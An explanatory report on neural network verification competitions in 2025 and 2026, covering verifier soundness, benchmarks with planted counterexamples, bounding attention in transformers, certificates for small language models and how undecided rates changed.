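None of ACT's 200 verdicts is known to be false, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false one because its proposers had removed the images on which a strong attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's other results give little reason to trust its verdicts. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and received three penalties for wrong answers on ACAS Xu and seven on Dist Shift.

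Something similar had happened in 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for 100% of the transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues also built the original version of the competition's SoundnessBench benchmark.

SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples the input set to search for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range it finds contains no violation, though the true range may be wider. Of its 204 "verified" verdicts in 2026, 194 came from ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and the lattice networks, where sound tools proved every true property and SobolBox received no penalties. Those 194 answers were therefore right, even though SobolBox had not proved them. On the image generators, it reported nine properties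 as true, one more than any sound verifier proved, and received two penalties.

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can use a statistical method called conformal prediction on networks too large for its exact analysis. The method runs the network on a sample of inputs and computes a range that should contain the output for a new random input with high probability. Like PROVERO, it can't rule out a rare counterexample. The competition's totals count these results as "verified", just like proofs. NNV came fifth in 2025, and sixth under an alternative scoring method the organisers also tried.

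Errors can also make the decided fraction too low. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, apparently because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. It gave correct verdicts on only 254 instances (8%), but would have reached 36% if all 955 penalised answers had been valid.

The surest test uses questions with known answers. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random logic formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Each property has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be made true. Half of the formulas can, so 50 properties are false and 50 are true. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, got all 100 right.

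### Hidden counterexamples

SAT ReLU covers only one simple type of network. To test others, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. They started with random inputs and labels. For half the inputs, they picked a second point near a corner of the allowed box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to correctly classify the points that an attack found elsewhere in the box.

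These two goals conflict, and training against new attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones. The researchers therefore kept reusing the points from the last 300 rounds. In the four settings where they trained without reusing earlier points, no counterexample stayed hidden.

They planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks and then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks failed to find 206 of them. On one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. If the misclassified region is a cube of about that size, its share of the box is roughly

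(0.00026 / 0.5)²⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁸²

Random sampling would never find it, so a method like SobolBox's could easily report that the property holds.

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported 10 of the 206 false properties as proved. All 10 involved networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, which incorrectly treated neighbouring patches as never overlapping or leaving gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 false properties as proved, on transformers and on a network with tanh units, for reasons that remain unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

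The competition relies on comparing tools' results to catch mistakes, and this works less well when the tools share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple use the same library, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation of a proof.

No verifier produced a false proof on the 137 instances with hidden counterexamples in convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks without pooling. This is somewhat reassuring because most of the competition's networks are of similar types, but the verifiers left most of these instances undecided, so there were few chances for error.

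In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample. Developers knew this from the public description, so they knew that any "verified" verdict was wrong. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties, but NeuralSAT also received eight penalties.

The original collection also includes 260 ordinary instances with no planted counterexample. They give a fairer comparison of network sizes than the competition does, because the same researchers built and trained all the networks in the same way. The table shows the share of these instances that each verifier proved for three convolutional designs, with 40 instances per design.

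| Convolutional layers | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | PyRAT | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 47.5% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |

All four verifiers proved less on the networks with three convolutional layers than on those with one. This fits the expectation that depth loosens bounds, but each row covers only four networks, and the three-layer networks also have more channels. Some of the unproved properties may be false, since attacks can miss counterexamples that nobody planted.

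Two of the 26 networks are transformers, with only 25 and 75 inputs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of their 20 ordinary instances.

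## Why are small transformers undecided more often than large convolutional networks?

The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided in 2026. On the CIFAR-100 convolutional networks, which have more than 30 times as many parameters, it left 40 of 200 undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. But the benchmarks' proposers also trained and filtered the two sets differently, so architecture may explain only part of the gap.

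### What attention computes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and square patches of the image in a vision transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The network first computes three new lists for each token i by ordinary weighted sums: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Then it combines them:

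1. It multiplies query i and key j entry by entry and adds up the products. After division by a constant, this gives a score sᵢⱼ.
2. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).
3. Token i's new list is the weighted average aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

A transformer layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel and then passes each token through a small feedforward network, often with ReLUs.

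The weights of a convolutional layer are constant after training, but the attention weights aᵢⱼ in a transformer depend on the input, so steps 1 and 3 both multiply two quantities that vary.

### Bounding a product

Suppose x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y between y₁ and y₂. Neither x − x₁ nor y − y₁ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives the first of these four bounds, and the other corners of the box give the rest:

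- xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁
- xy ≥ y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂
- xy ≤ y₂x + x₁y − x₁y₂
- xy ≤ y₁x + x₂y − x₂y₁

For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], the McCormick inequalities include xy ≥ 2x + y − 2 and xy ≤ 4x + y − 4. In the middle of the box, at x = 2 and y = 3, the true product is 6 and these bounds allow anything from 5 to 7. At the corner x = 3, y = 4, the true product is 12, but the first inequality gives a lower bound of only 8.

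The error of that lower bound is (x − 1)(y − 2), so its maximum is the width of x's range times the width of y's, here 2 × 2 = 4. Doubling both widths raises this maximum to 16, whereas the gap at an unstable ReLU only doubles when its range doubles. Product errors almost vanish when the ranges are very narrow, so a verifier can handle attention well at a small enough radius.

Products also lack two features that make ReLU networks manageable. A stable ReLU adds no error, but a product adds some whenever both factors vary. Splitting a ReLU at zero also removes its error completely, while splitting a product only reduces it. If a verifier splits the product xy by cutting x's range into m equal parts and y's into n, each of the mn cases has a maximum error mn times smaller, so reducing one product's error tenfold takes about ten cases.

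A verifier based on linear bounds uses one lower and one upper bound for each product. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and other researchers worked out which bounds minimise the average gap between them, and found two equally good solutions. But the best choice for one product may not give the best bound on the network's output, so Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, blend the two solutions. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so their verifier can adjust the proportions to make the final bound as tight as possible. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tested a similar blend and a method that bounds the product by quadratic functions and then takes tangents. Both methods outperformed the 2020 bounds and verified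 many instances that earlier methods could not.

Many transformer verifiers use zonotopes instead. A zonotope, as *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines it, is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 2 + β₁ and y = 3 + β₂, so

xy = 6 + 3β₁ + 2β₂ + β₁β₂

The last term isn't linear, so the verifier replaces it with a new unknown between −1 and 1. The resulting lower bound is 3x + 2y − 7, the average of the two McCormick lower bounds. Zonotopes are useful in long calculations because two values that depend on the same input share the same β, so the changes they have in common can cancel later.

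### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax is hard to bound because the same score appears in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range of 0.07 to 3.7 for each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) gives the true range, 0.12 to 0.88, but the verifier still has to replace this curve with straight lines.

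A verifier that bounds each attention weight separately can lose the fact that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 5, their weighted average must be 5, but separate bounds can allow anything from 1.2 to 8.8.

Standard transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a number lies between −1 and 1 after the subtraction and the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 1, a verifier that bounds the two separately gets a range of −10 to 10 for the result. The true range is usually much narrower, because a large number also raises the standard deviation.

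The competition's transformers avoid this problem because the α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation divides by constants estimated during training, so the trained layer is a weighted sum, which a verifier can handle exactly.

Errors from all these steps widen the ranges that enter the next layer, where the products magnify them again. As a rough model, suppose each layer adds the square of a range's width to the width itself. A width of 0.1 grows to only 0.14 after three layers, but a width of 1 grows to 2, then 6, then 42. A tenfold increase in radius therefore makes the final range about 300 times as wide. Real networks are more complicated, but the model illustrates why a deep transformer may be easy to verify at one radius and practically impossible to verify at a slightly larger one.

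### How much the filtering explains

Ladner and colleagues give the designs of the two competition networks. The numbers of patches and pairs follow from the 32 × 32 images.

| | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Pairs of patches scored, over all heads and layers | 96 | 2,304 |
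| Training | Adversarial examples at 2/255 | Adversarial examples at 1/255, plus an interval loss with weight 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The proposers set the radius at 1/255. They removed CIFAR-10 test images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, as well as those that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. They then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

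α,β-CROWN's undecided rate of 38.5% therefore applies only to images of intermediate difficulty. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so at most about 62% of the test images can have passed the filter. The undecided rate over the whole test set is then at most about 24%, and it would be about 12% if half of the correctly classified images passed.

Filtering doesn't explain the gap between the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, though. The same team used the same time limit and a similar filter for both, except that the CIFAR-100 filter kept some images with counterexamples. Excluding the 33 CIFAR-100 instances that it falsified, α,β-CROWN left 40 of the remaining 167 undecided, or 24%, still well below the transformers' 38.5%.

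Differences in training could explain much of the remaining gap. Ladner and colleagues mention that the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN, so their training directly optimized for tight bounds. The transformers were trained mainly on adversarial examples, which can make a network robust while leaving its bounds very loose, as Mao and colleagues found with convolutional networks. The filter may have made this effect look smaller, because it removed the images on which CROWN training had worked best.

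### Different architectures with similar training

The experiments of Shi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They built GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits non-linear operations other than ReLUs. Zero is an obvious place to split a ReLU, whereas products and exponentials have no obvious splitting point. GenBaB therefore computes good splitting points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for the transformers. During the search, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound.

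They trained several kinds of network on adversarial CIFAR-10 examples with a radius of 1/255 and verified the networks at the same radius, allowing 300 seconds per instance. They again removed the images that plain CROWN could verify or an attack could break, and kept at most 100 of the rest per network. The table includes fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and LSTMs, which read a sequence in steps and multiply varying quantities at each one.

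| Network type | Networks | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with ReLUs, 1–2 layers | 4 | 1–15% | 73–90% |
| Fully connected, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 3 | 27–44% | 39–82% |
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 4 | 16–43% | 24–64% |
| Fully connected, sine | 3 | 2–4% | 22–60% |
| Fully connected, tanh | 2 | 6–25% | 10–49% |
| LSTM | 2 | 9–16% | 14–20% |

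The transformers were among the hardest networks to verify without splitting, but generally the easiest with it. Most of the improvement came from splitting their ReLUs. Of 300 transformer instances, α,β-CROWN proved 22 without splitting, 235 by splitting only ReLUs, and 242 by splitting everything. Splitting helped the LSTMs little. They also multiply varying quantities, but have no ReLUs. This suggests that products and smooth functions are a serious obstacle when they dominate a network, but that branch and bound can still verify many instances on a small transformer by splitting its ReLUs. Shi and colleagues didn't test convolutional ReLU networks under the same conditions, so these results don't settle how transformers compare with them.

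Widening the layers of four-layer fully connected networks from 100 to 200 to 500 neurons lowered the proved share from 82% to 65% to 39% with GeLU, and from 60% to 35% to 22% with sine.

Depth had no such effect in the transformers. GenBaB proved 121 of 159 instances (76%) on the one-layer networks and 121 of 141 (86%) on the two-layer ones. However, the filter selected different images for each network. If it removed most of the images that were easy to verify on the one-layer networks, the remaining images could be harder than those left for the two-layer networks.

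### Larger attention networks without the filter

Shi and colleagues also tested three single-layer attention networks that Dennis Wei and others had trained on handwritten digits in 2023. Shi's team used 500 test images at a radius of 0.02 and don't describe any filtering. The last column gives the share of images that survived the attack but that GenBaB couldn't verify.

| Network | Survived the attack | Proved with Wei's softmax bounds | Proved by α,β-CROWN without splitting | Proved by GenBaB | Undecided |
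|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 463 | 406 | 444 | 450 | 2.8% |
| Medium | 479 | 358 | 388 | 455 | 5.0% |
| Big | 482 | 206 | 176 | 232 | 51.9% |

The undecided share rises from 3% to 52% as the networks grow, even though the attack succeeded least often on the largest one. Fewer proofs therefore seem to succeed because the proof method works less well on larger networks, not because those networks are more fragile. Three networks are too few to estimate a growth rate, and training may have differed in ways that affect the bounds, but these results are the most direct evidence that verification gets harder as attention networks grow.

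Wei's method, which uses bounds designed for softmax, proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN without splitting on the two smaller networks but more on the largest. Better softmax bounds may therefore matter more as attention networks grow. Shi and colleagues note that GenBaB's splitting doesn't depend on which linear bounds it uses, so a verifier could combine it with Wei's softmax bounds.

### What has been certified about language models

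Text adds a difficulty because words are discrete. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and most robustness properties allow small changes to these numbers. The allowed range may not contain the embedding of any other word, in which case a proof covers a continuous set of artificial inputs but no reworded sentences.

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues applied linear bounds to small transformers that classify text. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses a form of zonotope and certified radii 28 times as large on average as earlier work had. But DeepT proved only 2 of the 300 harder vision instances that GenBaB later attempted. Those instances exclude the ones plain CROWN could prove, so they don't reflect DeepT's success rate on ordinary images.

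More recent work has moved to pretrained language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for two of them:

- BERT-tiny has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, and this version classifies the sentiment of sentences. The property is that small changes to the embedded sentence don't change the predicted class.
- GPT-2, in its smallest version, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The property is that the model's preferred next token stays ahead of the other 50,256 in its vocabulary.

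The method approximates the model by its slopes around the original input, which it represents as a zonotope. It computes slopes for only some of the 50,257 output scores because computing them for all would take too much work. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of what appear to be 50 GPT-2 inputs.

These certificates are not strictly sound, because they depend on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% at the same radius, but some certificates in the tests were false. With a multiplier of 2.0, none were false in 450 combinations of input and radius across the two models. This is encouraging evidence that the certificates are usually right, but one could still be false for an untested input.

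*Language Models That Walk the Talk* uses zonotopes to certify fairness properties. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

The strongest whole-model result for GPT-2 covers one next token, for selected inputs, under tiny changes to their embeddings, and it lacks a strict soundness guarantee. A 200-token reply would require a chain of 200 such results, which still wouldn't show that the reply was true or harmless. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, is about 1,400 times as large as the smallest version of GPT-2.

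## Has the undecided rate fallen as verifiers improved?

Current verifiers settle questions that earlier ones could not, but the competition's overall undecided rate rose between 2025 and 2026 because harder benchmarks were added to the regular track. Measuring progress therefore requires comparing results on the same questions over time.

The longest comparison is for ACAS Xu, the set of small collision-avoidance networks. Guy Katz and colleagues published its ten properties in 2017. Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN decided all 186 instances in both 2025 and 2026, and its proofs typically took about two seconds, excluding start-up.

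A benchmark can't show further improvement once a verifier decides every instance in it. Few of the benchmarks that still have undecided instances have kept the same form for long. CIFAR-100, for example, had four networks in 2022 and now has two, so an undecided rate from 2022 would partly reflect networks that its proposers have since dropped.

### The same benchmarks a year apart

The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN decided in 2025 and 2026 on seven benchmarks where it left some undecided. It ran on the same type of machine in both years.

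| Benchmark | Instances | Decided in 2025 | Decided in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 200 | 129 (64.5%) | 160 (80.0%) |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 200 | 175 (87.5%) | 177 (88.5%) |
| CORA, digits and photographs | 180 | 153 (85.0%) | 152 (84.4%) |
| MetaRoom, indoor scenes | 100 | 99 (99.0%) | 99 (99.0%) |
| YOLO, object detection | 72 | 61 (84.7%) | 66 (91.7%) |
| ml4acopf, power grids | 69 | 63 (91.3%) | 68 (98.6%) |
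| Traffic signs | 45 | 43 (95.6%) | 36 (80.0%) |

Not all of these changes come from the verifier, because many proposers draw new instances each year. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 properties in 2025 and 418 in 2026, and refuted all the others, so the two sets of properties must differ. In the malware benchmark, which it also decided completely, the number of true properties changed from 131 to 121.

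New images may explain the drop on traffic signs. That benchmark uses only nine images, each at five radii, and in 2026 nearly all the undecided instances seem to have been at the smallest radius. A few images that are harder to attack would be enough to add several undecided instances. A change in α,β-CROWN's search for counterexamples could have had the same effect. The gain on ml4acopf more likely comes from a better verifier, since that benchmark's proposers generate the instances with a fixed random seed.

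The gain of 31 instances on CIFAR-100 is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. If the proposers drew both samples in the same way and the verifier had not changed, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about 9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But NeuralSAT's count also rose from 112 to 137 on this benchmark, although the competition reports list the same version of its code for both years.

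Comparing results on the same instances can show whether NeuralSAT improved in other ways. Five benchmarks (ACAS Xu, cersyve, LinearizeNN, NN4Sys and SAT ReLU) had the same numbers of true and false properties in 2025 and 2026, so their 552 instances were probably the same. For each year, the table adds up the results on these benchmarks, which Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues report for 2026.

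| Verifier | Decided in 2025, out of 552 | Decided in 2026, out of 552 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 552 | 552 |
| NeuralSAT | 476 | 476 |
| CORA (the tool) | 354 | 354 |
| PyRAT | 352 | 509 |
| nnenum | 312 | 299 |
| NNV | 189 | 323 |

NeuralSAT's total did not change, which suggests that the CIFAR-100 images drawn in 2026 were easier. If easier images explain NeuralSAT's whole gain of 25, improvements to α,β-CROWN might account for only about six of its 31 extra instances. The evidence for this isn't strong, because NeuralSAT also decided two more cersyve instances and three fewer ACAS Xu instances than the year before, so its code or settings may have changed. Better algorithms probably account for between six and 31 of the extra CIFAR-100 instances.

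PyRAT's improvement is easier to explain. Its team had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, and 123 of its 157 extra instances came from NN4Sys. A tool's undecided rate can thus fall a lot because of a hardware change, without any advance in the best available methods.

Comparing the best reported result each year would be even more misleading. On CIFAR-100, the best result fell from 95% to 80%. The 95% came from NNV, which reported 190 of the 200 properties as true in 2025. At least 19 of these verdicts must have been wrong, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 properties.

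### Why the overall rate rose

α,β-CROWN's decided fraction fell from 95.4% to 93.8% across the whole regular track, but the fall disappears when the benchmarks are grouped by whether they were in the track in both years.

| Benchmarks in the regular track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 carried over without a redesign | 2,504 of 2,628 (95.3%) | 2,536 of 2,628 (96.5%) |
| 2 redesigned (cGAN and SoundnessBench) | 71 of 71 (100%) | 79 of 81 (97.5%) |
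| 8 that joined in 2026 | – | 549 of 664 (82.7%) |
| All | 2,575 of 2,699 (95.4%) | 3,164 of 3,373 (93.8%) |

On the 14 benchmarks carried over, the number of instances that α,β-CROWN failed to decide fell by about a quarter, from 124 to 92. CIFAR-100 accounted for 31 of the net gain of 32 decided instances. TinyImageNet added two, CORA lost one, and the counts for the other 11 benchmarks did not change. α,β-CROWN had already decided every instance on ten of those 11, and 99 of the 100 instances on MetaRoom.

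The new benchmarks lowered the overall decided fraction, and the vision transformers accounted for most of the drop. Without them, the decided fraction in 2026 would have been 95.8%, slightly above the 2025 level. The teams had voted them into the regular track. Benchmarks with less support go into an extended track, which the organisers introduced in 2024. The overall rate therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the teams want to compete on.

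The extended track of 2026 was far easier for α,β-CROWN, which decided all 245 instances. Four of the track's six benchmarks use only a new property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which, unlike the old one, can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. On one of the new benchmarks, which appears to compare versions of the collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and the tool CORA 32. Verifiers are thus also improving by handling new kinds of properties, and the undecided rate on old benchmarks does not measure this improvement.

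The two tracks together give 3,409 of 3,618 instances, or 94.2%. This measures progress no better than the 93.8% figure, because it also combines old questions with new ones.

### What changed inside the verifiers

Work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, which reports four consecutive wins in the competition. The tool also came first in 2025 and 2026. It still uses the same basic procedure of bound propagation and branch and bound, but each step can now prove more.

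Much of the speed comes from bounding many cases at once on a GPU. Early complete verifiers often handed each case to a linear programming solver, which gives tight bounds but usually works through cases one at a time on a CPU. Bound propagation consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which GPUs do quickly. But simple bound propagation wasted some of the information gained from a split.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and bound propagation gives

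margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

The right-hand side can be as low as −1.5, so the question is undecided. The verifier then splits a neuron whose input is x₁ + x₂. When the neuron is active, x₁ + x₂ can't be negative, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the property holds. But if a method keeps only a separate range for each input, its lower bound stays at −1.5, because x₁ and x₂ can each still take any value from −1 to 1.

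β-CROWN, introduced in 2021, brings the split back into the bound. Since x₁ + x₂ is not negative in this case, subtracting β times it, for any β ≥ 0, can only make the right-hand side smaller. The result is therefore still a valid lower bound:

margin ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5

With β = 0, the minimum is −1.5 as before. With β = 0.5 it is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, which is positive and so proves the case. The verifier searches for good values of β by following the slope of the bound, and can do this for many cases in parallel. It gets much of the benefit of linear programming without calling a solver.

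Cutting planes carry information from one part of the search to another. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case where neuron C is inactive, A is active and B is inactive, and the proof didn't need the condition on C. Then no counterexample anywhere can have A active and B inactive. Let a be 1 if A is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define b in the same way for B. The verifier can now add the constraint

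a ≤ b

to the cases where C is active. This helps even before it has split A or B there, because the relaxation allows a and b to be fractions. The constraint rules out combinations such as a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, and so tightens the bound. GCP-CROWN made it possible to include such constraints in bound propagation. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives them from cases the verifier has already closed.

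Clip-and-Verify, which was added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, shrinks the region that the verifier has to check in each case. In the example, a counterexample must have a margin of zero or less, which is possible only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0.5, and the same limit applies to x₂ by symmetry. The verifier can therefore shrink the original square to one from −1 to 0.5 in each direction, with 56% of the area. It can then recompute the neurons' ranges on the smaller square, where some unstable neurons may become stable.

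*Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* and *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, two pages on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, show the effect of different versions of this technique. The LSNC problems concern the stability of controllers, and NN4Sys covers networks for databases and video streaming.

| Version | LSNC cases | LSNC time | NN4Sys cases | NN4Sys time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
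| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping with reordering | 66.4 million | 98 s | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

A count of cases alone can make an algorithm look much better than it is in practice. On LSNC, complete clipping cut the number of cases to about one twenty-seventh but reduced the running time by only 27%, because each case took about 20 times as long. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer overall, while the less compute-intensive version with reordering reduced the running time by about a quarter.

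All four versions verified the same number of properties, 40 on LSNC and 194 on NN4Sys, because α,β-CROWN could prove all of them within the time limit even without the improvement. On benchmarks where the verifier runs out of time, the same improvement could turn some timeouts into proofs, depending on how close those instances were to finishing.

### How much depends on the tool

The decided fraction depends more on the choice of verifier than on a year of progress. On CIFAR-100 in 2026, it ranged from 16% for n2v, a new tool from Vanderbilt University, to 80% for α,β-CROWN, whose rate had risen by 15.5 percentage points in a year.

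SuperSimple is a minimal tool that combines an attack with bounds but never splits, so it serves as a baseline for seeing where the advanced methods help. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track.

| Verdict | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple as a share of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| Verified | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |

A simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that the winning verifier finds, so nearly all the benefit of branch and bound comes from proofs. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers from basic ones. SuperSimple decided 147 of the 180 CORA instances, only five fewer than the best tools. The 28 instances that even the best tools leave undecided therefore look like a separate, much harder group rather than the end of a gradual scale.

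Different verifiers can also succeed on different instances. In 2024, Matthias König and colleagues compared several verifiers on 79 networks and found that none was best on every problem. They argued that a suitable combination of tools could decide more instances in the same time. They did not tune the tools for each benchmark, whereas the competition lets developers choose their own settings.

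With that tuning, α,β-CROWN decided at least as many instances as any other tool on all but one regular-track benchmark in 2026, leaving aside the tools whose "verified" verdicts are unreliable. The exception was TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck decided one more instance. But these totals don't show whether the tools decided the same instances, so other tools may have decided some that α,β-CROWN did not. A user with an unfamiliar network would also not have the α,β-CROWN team's settings for it.

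Verifiers designed for ordinary software do far worse. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of C code built by Manino and colleagues, includes complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On these networks, the share of instances that such verifiers solve falls below 10%.

Dedicated verifiers routinely handle networks of this size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software verifiers check whether the property holds in floating-point arithmetic, which is a stricter requirement. Still, the results show that a low decided fraction can come from applying the wrong method to a network of modest size. They also mean that guarantees about the deployed code lag behind guarantees about the mathematical model.

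### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck came second in 2026, its first year. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the process in a July 2026 post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding" (vibe coding means having an AI system write code from instructions in ordinary language).

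Vibecheck, as described in Ladner and colleagues, combines most of the field's established techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, the tuned linear bounds of α-CROWN and an exact solver for problems with yes-or-no choices. It also has a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its creators call "maybe new".

Vibecheck decided 3,108 instances in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers. The two tools decided the same number on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN decided more on ten. Its largest leads were on traffic signs (14 instances), the vision transformers (12) and NN4Sys (10). Bak's group also entered a new version of nnenum, its older verifier, which decided 1,378 instances and received 58 penalties.

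An AI system can therefore help two researchers build a verifier close to the state of the art in a couple of months, whereas α,β-CROWN has been in development since 2020. Such help could quickly reduce the undecided verdicts caused by unsupported operations, poor use of hardware or missing techniques. It is less clear that AI helps with the instances that every tool leaves undecided. Vibecheck could build on α,β-CROWN's published methods, and on the benchmarks with the most undecided instances it did about as well as α,β-CROWN or worse.

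The lack of penalties is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every proof is correct, because a tool loses points for a false "verified" verdict only if another tool refutes it. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for verifiers whose code few people have read in detail.

### What a longer time limit buys

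More time can only raise the fraction of instances a verifier decides, but the size of the gain varies widely. Ladner and colleagues list running times for individual instances, so we can work out which would have been decided under shorter limits. The first 45 instances appear to be one ACAS Xu property checked on all 45 networks. The property holds for all of them, and nnenum proved all 45 instances without a GPU.

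| Time limit | Decided by nnenum, out of 45 | Undecided rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8 | 82% |
| 4 s | 18 | 60% |
| 8 s | 26 | 42% |
| 16 s | 37 | 18% |
| 32 s | 42 | 7% |
| 64 s | 44 | 2% |
| 116 s (the actual limit) | 45 | 0% |

Each doubling of the time limit up to 16 seconds settled 8 to 11 more instances. Later doublings settled fewer because few instances were left. The networks all have the same architecture and were checked for the same property, yet the slowest proof took almost 80 times as long as the fastest. Differences in the trained weights alone can evidently make a network much harder to verify.

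On this property, a better verifier reduced undecided verdicts as much as a much longer time limit would have. PyRAT, running on a GPU, proved each of the 45 instances in under three seconds, while nnenum took 78 seconds on its slowest. To decide every instance, nnenum therefore needed a time limit about 28 times as long as PyRAT's.

These networks have only five inputs, and extra time doesn't always help as much with image classifiers. On the digit classifiers of Duong and colleagues, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 200 to 900 seconds cut the undecided rate from 15% to 8%. But allowing 20 minutes for each of Li and Nguyen's 55 timed-out convolutional instances settled only 7 of them.

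The result for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark falls between these two. α,β-CROWN originally decided 24 of the 60 instances within 100 seconds and 42 within 1,000. In the competition, where the time limit averaged at most 360 seconds, it decided 38. It therefore probably decided most of the instances that had originally taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds within the shorter competition limit.

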